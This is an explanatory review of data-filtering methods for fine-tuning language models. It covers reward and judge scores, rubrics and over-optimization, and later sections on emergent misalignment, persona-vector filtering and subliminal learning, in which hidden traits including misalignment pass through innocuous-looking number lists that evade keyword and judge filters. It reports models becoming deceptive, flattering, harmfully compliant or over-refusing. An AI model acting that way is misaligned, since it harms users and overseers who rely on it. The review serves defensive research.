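Meta filtered the fine-tuning data for its Llama 3 models with two learned scores, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One came from a reward model. The other came from an earlier Llama 3 model prompted as a judge, which rated general examples on a three-point scale covering accuracy, instruction following and tone, and coding examples on a two-point scale. Meta kept an example if its reward model score was in the top quarter or the judge gave it the highest rating.

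The paper reports "high disagreement rates" between the two scores but gives no figure. If, for example, the judge gave its highest rating to 30% of the pool and its ratings were independent of the reward scores, the two tests would disagree on 40% of the examples and the combined filter would keep 47.5%.

Meta chose the combination because it had the best recall on an internal test set, meaning it kept the largest share of the good examples. This is weak evidence for the rule, because adding a second way to pass can never reduce recall. A second way to pass can also let in more bad examples, and the paper does not report how many.

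Meta then grouped similar conversations, ranked each group by quality score times difficulty score, and went down each ranking, skipping any example too similar to one it had already kept. Learned models produced the scores, and a fixed rule combined them and kept the selected examples varied.

Meta used a stricter filter for code. The judge gave one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only examples that earned both. Benchmark scores fell at first, mainly because the filter removed too many difficult problems. Meta solved this by revising responses to the hardest problems until they passed.

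Combining several overall scores works best when their errors are independent. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, an error shared by all judges has a variance of .5, and each judge's own error has a variance of 1. One judge then has a validity of .63 and the average of ten judges .79, but even a thousand judges could not exceed .82. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the shared errors from the pattern of correlations between judges and removes them, which reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges. By default, its method for numerical scores treats whatever the judges share most strongly as quality, even if that is a preference for long answers.

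### Preference pairs with a wide margin

Developers can also filter preference pairs by how much better the chosen response is. Meta asked people to grade the strength of each preference on four levels and discarded pairs in the lower two, where the responses were similar. Wang and colleagues used reward scores for a similar purpose, generating ten responses to each prompt and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

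In theory, pairs with wider margins have fewer wrong labels. The reward model's equation translates a margin of 0.2 into a 55% chance that a rater would agree with the label, and a margin of 2 into an 88% chance. But a wide margin may reflect a bias in the reward model. If the reward model overrates length, the widest margins will often be between long and short responses, and training on those pairs will teach the new model to write longer responses.

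The results so far don't show whether filtering by margin helps. Further training on Nvidia's wide-margin pairs changed a model's score from 8.04 to 8.09 on MT-Bench, from 41.8 to 42.5 on Arena-Hard, and from 30.7 to 29.2 on length-corrected AlpacaEval. These changes are small, and Wang and colleagues did not train on random pairs for comparison. In early work on summarization, discarding comparisons that raters were unsure about made the reward model worse.

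### Adding up a rubric or letting the judge weigh it

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared adding up scores on separate criteria with giving one overall score based on the same criteria, and the overall score did better. The scores were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to filtering a fixed pool of data.

For each medical or science question, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o-mini then used the rubric to judge responses from Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained. In the explicit version, GPT-4o-mini marked each criterion as met or not, and the score was the total weight of the criteria met (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for an avoided pitfall) divided by the total weight of all criteria. In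 the implicit version, it read the whole rubric and gave a single grade from 1 to 10. The implicit version had the best results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed sums as potentially brittle.

One of their rubrics shows how adding up points can favor a dangerous response. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. Suppose response A carefully works through the calculation and recommends all 780 units. It meets one essential criterion, two important ones and an optional one, for 2.7 of 5.3 possible points, or .51. Response B recommends 150 units and explains the danger, but shows no calculation. It meets one essential criterion and one important one and avoids the pitfall, for 2.6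 points, or .49.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it compensation when easy criteria make up for a critical one that the response misses. One remedy is to group criteria so that a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes another problem, which occurs when the judge scores each criterion between 0 and 1. If meeting one criterion raises its score from .1 to .9 and meeting another raises its score only from .4 to .6, the first counts four times as much even though the weights are equal. This is the old mistake of adding indicators without first putting them on a common scale.

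Labeling each criterion's importance made little difference. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the trained model scored 38.8% without the importance labels, 37.2% with them, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria.

A list of separate criteria can improve a judge's overall verdict even if no formula adds them up. In a related experiment, a judge that gave an overall grade without a rubric produced a model that scored 23.9%, compared with 35.9% when the judge had a rubric. Part of this gain came from reference answers that the rubric's writer had seen, but rubrics written without them still raised the score to 32.0%.

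### When selection becomes too strict

A learned score only approximates quality, and strict selection favors examples that the score overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by treating one large reward model as the true, or "gold", standard and training smaller models to imitate it. As the researchers selected responses more strictly by a smaller model's score, that score kept rising while the gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern called over-optimization.

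The curve depends on how far selection moves the responses from where they started. The paper measures this distance as d, the square root of a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the selector picks the best of several responses, the gold score follows

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. A filter that keeps a share q of a large pool makes each kept example 1/q times as common as before, which gives a divergence of ln(1/q). With invented values of 1 for α and .3 for β, the law would predict these results for a filter:

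| Retention rate | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 2.15 | 0.76 |
| 0.1% | 2.63 | 0.56 |

In this example, keeping the top 0.1% is worse than keeping half the pool. The earlier formula, validity times selection intensity, cannot predict this drop because it assumes that the score and the true value are jointly normal even at the extremes. A real filter's curve would depend on its own α and β, and a developer would need training runs at several retention rates to find the peak.

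*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the turning point as depending on the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Selection should presumably be gentler when that number is small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and correcting for length did not fix the problem.

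LLM judges' scores are also risky to train on, because they don't distinguish well between good responses. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the average scores of the best and worst reasoning models were only about 1.5 points apart, compared with 3.5 points for models without instruction tuning. The paper warns that training on such scores could reward the judge's quirks instead of real differences in quality.

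The best evidence that a formula resists over-optimization comes from Go and colleagues. They also used large reward models as the gold standard and trained each kind of selector on the gold model's preferences. They then had each selector choose from more and more candidates, and calculated the rank correlation between its own average score and the gold score as that number grew.

| Selector | HH-RLHF | SHP |
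|---|---|---|
| Formula with GPT-3.5's ratings | .997 | .981 |
| Formula with Flan-T5's ratings | .926 | .928 |
| Ordinary reward model | .665 | .057 |

On SHP, stricter selection by the ordinary reward model raised that model's own score but had almost no consistent effect on the gold score. The formula using GPT-3.5's ratings was tested under easier conditions, with at most 16 candidates instead of 256, but the formula using Flan-T5's ratings was tested on the full range. A formula with 14 weights can learn few accidental patterns from its training data. But it still depends on the language model's ratings, and a strict enough filter could fill the training set with responses that the model wrongly rates as factual.

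## Finding training data that would teach bad behaviour

Most of the selectors described so far are meant to keep examples that make a model more capable or improve its answers. A developer may also want to remove examples that would change the model's character, for instance by making it malicious, deceptive or prone to flattery. Such examples can be fluent and on topic. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

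### Scoring an example with a persona vector

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Persona Vectors* represented character traits as directions in a model's activations, the vectors that its layers produce as it processes text. Lambert and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describe the extraction, which starts from a plain description of the trait:

1. The developer prompts the model to show the trait, for instance to answer as an evil assistant would, and separately prompts it to suppress the trait.
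2. The model answers under both kinds of prompt while the developer records its activations.
3. The developer averages the activations in each group and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is the persona vector.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula that turns this vector into a filter:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

Here v is the persona vector, x is a prompt, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt, and a stands for the activations. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. If v has a length of 1, the result is the projection, which measures how far the activations lie in the direction of the trait. The formula subtracts the projection of the model's own answer because training on an example that resembles what the model already says will hardly change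 the model.

Suppose a model had only two activations. They average (3, 2) over its evil answers and (−1, −1) over its answers with the trait suppressed. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The table shows scores for two invented training examples.

| Example | Training answer | Model's own answer | Projections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to leave a smoke alarm without a battery | (2.0, 1.0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.2 and 0.7 | 1.5 |
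| A villain's speech for a school play | (3.0, 1.0) | (2.5, 1.5) | 3.0 and 2.9 | 0.1 |

The subtraction brings the score for the villain's speech close to zero, because the model would have written something similar. The speech would otherwise look worse than the dangerous advice.

The score is 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the two answers on each activation. This is an indicator formula. A real model has thousands of activations, which are learned features that are hard to name. The weights come from comparing two groups of answers, so finding them takes no training runs, but it also means they haven't been fitted to how trained models behave. The formula finds only traits that the developer thought to describe, so it can't handle a broken-leg case, where a fact outside the formula should override the score.

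### Tests with known bad examples

Kowal and colleagues built four datasets, each half benign and half one kind of bad data: malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, or math solutions with mistakes. They compared projection scores with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how giving an example more weight would change the model. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had an LLM judge rate how evil the new models' answers were.

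Projection scores did better than influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as it did for the opinions and medical advice datasets. On the math mistakes, the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions, and the version without the subtraction sometimes failed entirely. A method that combines persona vectors with gradients did best on all four datasets, but it took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples. The projection difference took 142 seconds, mostly because the model has to write its own answers. The version without the subtraction doesn't need those answers and took 57 seconds.

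A good LLM judge can do even better when the bad examples are openly bad. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used each method to remove 6,000 examples. Their linear probe is similar to a persona vector, but its weights come from a logistic regression instead of a difference between averages.

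| Method | Bad examples removed | Benign examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.0% |

Nearly a quarter of what the probe removed was harmless, compared with under 3% for the judge. But the number of bad examples removed does not fully explain the results. Comparing activations before and after training caught fewer bad examples than influence functions did, yet it left half as much misalignment. Some bad examples apparently do more damage than others, and a yes-or-no label does not show which ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the harmfulness classifier WildGuard correctly labeled every training example as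 harmful, so the researchers could not use its labels to rank them.

### Tests on real chat and preference data

Kowal and colleagues also filtered OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its MT-Bench score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% with the lowest projections gave the same MT-Bench score and an evil score of 0.8. The filter therefore prevented most of the increase in the evil score, though that increase was small.

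The interpretability company Goodfire found a larger problem in the preference data for OLMo 2 7B, an open model. During preference training, the model had learned to comply with certain harmful requests it previously refused. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire's researchers averaged the difference in activations between compliant answers and refusals on 150 such requests. They then ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses matched the direction of that average.

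Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful compliance by 63%, more than an LLM judge or a gradient method achieved. Scores for math, instruction following and unnecessary refusals did not get worse, so removing any false alarms among the 30,000 did little damage. Many of the top pairs looked mislabeled, with a compliant answer marked as better than a refusal. Swapping the labels instead of removing the pairs reduced harmful compliance by 78%, with a small loss in math. But when the researchers removed only a few pairs, the judge and the gradient method did better.

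Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge, but the $30 does not include building the probe. The comparison also favoured the probe, because its direction came from the exact failure the researchers wanted to fix, while the judge rated toxicity in general. The researchers needed the finished model to find that direction, so their method can diagnose a failure after training but cannot screen new data for unknown failures.

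Rosser and Lee had much less success with ordinary assistant habits. They fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors that appeared, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these, removing the 10% of examples that a judge, probe or gradient method flagged as responsible worked no better than removing a random 10%. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", so a 10% cut could have removed all of them. Even deleting all the bold formatting from the data did not reduce the model's use of it.

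Training only on coding problems also brought out the behaviors, some of them more weakly. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had acquired most of them before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant data brings them out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result for malicious behavior in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tracing the internal features behind emergent misalignment to stories about villains and domination in pretraining text. Filtering the fine-tuning data cannot remove what a model already learned from such stories.

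Refusal was the exception. Removing the flagged examples made Rosser and Lee's model refuse less, and adding flagged examples to the coding data made the model trained on it refuse more. A filter that covers refusals poorly could therefore cause serious harm.

### After moderation has removed the obvious cases

A more demanding test uses data from which another filter has already removed the openly bad examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, that had passed OpenAI's moderation filter for fine-tuning data. A language model reads a forecast of the bad behaviors the dataset is likely to cause, then decides which examples to drop.

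An indicator formula forecasts the risk that training on a dataset will cause a given failure, such as deception. An LLM reads the dataset and rates how coherently it pushes a model toward that failure and how broadly it pushes toward misbehavior in general. A logistic regression combines these two ratings with how often the failure occurred in earlier training runs and how often the model showed it before this training. Given one case where training caused the failure and one where it didn't, the formula scored the first as riskier 80% of the time. The best of 17 leading language models did so 65% of the time when asked directly.

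When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers, it ranked cases almost as well as the formula (78.5%), but its probabilities were much less accurate, with an average squared error of .206 compared with .134 for the formula. About 22% of the test cases were failures, so always answering "22%" would have given a lower error, about .17. The judge was useful for collecting information but poor at combining it, as in the studies of human experts.

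The evidence that a second filter helps after moderation is weak. On multiple-choice questions about how to behave, the filter with forecasts led to the least added misalignment on all four models tested, though a filter without forecasts tied with it on one. But results were mixed when the filter was compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, concerning behavior rose by .09 after training on the filtered data and by .13 without filtering, but the error bars overlapped.

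### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Filtering works only if the harm is concentrated in some of the examples. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where it isn't, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that visibly referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student was a copy of the same model without the instruction, and its preference for owls increased. The effect also occurred with other animals, with code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and with misalignment instead of a harmless preference.

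Rules are of little use here, because text that contains only correctly formatted numbers passes every check for words or topics. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested keyword rules and a GPT-4o judge on innocuous-looking datasets that carried hidden preferences, and neither detected any of these preferences. Their own method averages a model's activations over a whole dataset, then adds this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favorite, in percent.

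| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method predicted the right direction in three of four cases but greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result. A developer who doesn't already know the answer could not pick the best strength this way. A prediction took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for training the model.

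van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a logistic regression to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would pick the right one 53% of the time, which is useless for filtering single examples. If its scores are normally distributed, however, 53% means that the two averages are about 0.11 standard deviations apart. Over 10,000 sequences of each kind, that is a gap of more than seven standard errors. Comparing whole datasets might therefore reveal a trait that no check of single examples can, provided that the 53% is not itself a chance result and that the developer has clean data from the same model for comparison.

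Simple counts contain part of the signal in some models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only each number's frequency. The new lists produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher in parameter space (as summarized by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*).

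A simplified version shows why. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount δ, and let J describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A small step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The part of this change that points toward the teacher is proportional to

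δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is a square and so cannot be negative. The topic of the prompts affects only J, so the result holds for lists of numbers too. If the student starts from other parameters, its outputs respond differently, the two J's no longer match, and the product can have either sign.

The theorem assumes identical starting parameters and a single tiny step, while real training takes many larger steps on sampled and filtered text. It doesn't guarantee that the student will show any particular trait, because a small move toward the teacher may have no visible effect. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that got its preference from an instruction, since that teacher's parameters are the same as the student's.

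Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this last case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, which they extracted much like a persona vector. Training shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed the teacher's direction from its activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

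### Replications and exceptions

Later experiments confirm the effect but show that it varies a great deal. In van der Weijden and colleagues' replication, a Qwen2.5-7B student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Qwen students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name that animal.

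In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, changed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues observed it in a small model with full fine-tuning, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. Useful skills can apparently spread this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got better at counting letters by training on ordinary Alpaca instructions answered by a version of itself that counted letters well.

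Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student must have in common. The table shows how often a Pythia student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student, and the median increase in those runs.

| What teacher and student share | Runs above all comparisons | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
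| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually far weaker without one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. The paper also cites experiments in which preferences hidden in ordinary prose passed between model families, so using another company's model to write the data is not a reliable safeguard.

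Egan and colleagues developed a way to find a hidden trait without knowing what it is. They train copies of the base model on several different datasets from one teacher and compare how the parameters change. A trait should change them in much the same way each time, while the changes from skills vary with the task. The method weights each direction by its average change divided by the variance of that change. If the trait's direction has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.04, it gets a weight of 25, while a skill's direction with an average of 4 and a variance of 4 gets a weight of 1. The full version also accounts for correlations between directions, as does the linear discriminant analysis that Hand defended.

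The method recovered hidden animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, and removing the direction it found suppressed them with almost no effect on performance on the tasks. But the method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, so someone has to amplify the direction and see what changes. It also requires several training runs, so it cannot replace a filter that works before training.

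### Using a direction in another model

A persona vector is a list of weights for one model's activations, and the same position in another model's list may represent something else. Blank and colleagues tested whether each model's direction for a trait helped it predict text from another model with the same trait. OLMo's directions made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's ordinary text. But the directions did help when the two models were versions of OLMo 3.

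Closely related models seem to be the best candidates for sharing a vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector from a related fine-tuned model worked where the usual extraction had failed. But even within one model, the vector depends on how the developer extracts it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors for the same trait extracted from descriptions, dialogues and stories had cosine similarities below .5, so they could rank training examples quite differently.

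The training method can also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which LoRA training on insecure code moved a model along its persona direction, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. A developer who changes the base model can easily extract a new vector from the same description of the trait, but still needs training runs to check that it predicts behavior.

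The way bad behavior spreads between subjects is more consistent across models. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on bad advice in one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe answers in that subject and in others. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the two rates fell close to a straight line that was similar for most models. A line fitted to four of the models explained a median of 67% of the variance in the fifth model's unsafe answers, and 94% for flattery. Developers can therefore measure a bad trait in a new model on the subject of its training data, then use results from older models to estimate how far the trait will spread to other subjects.
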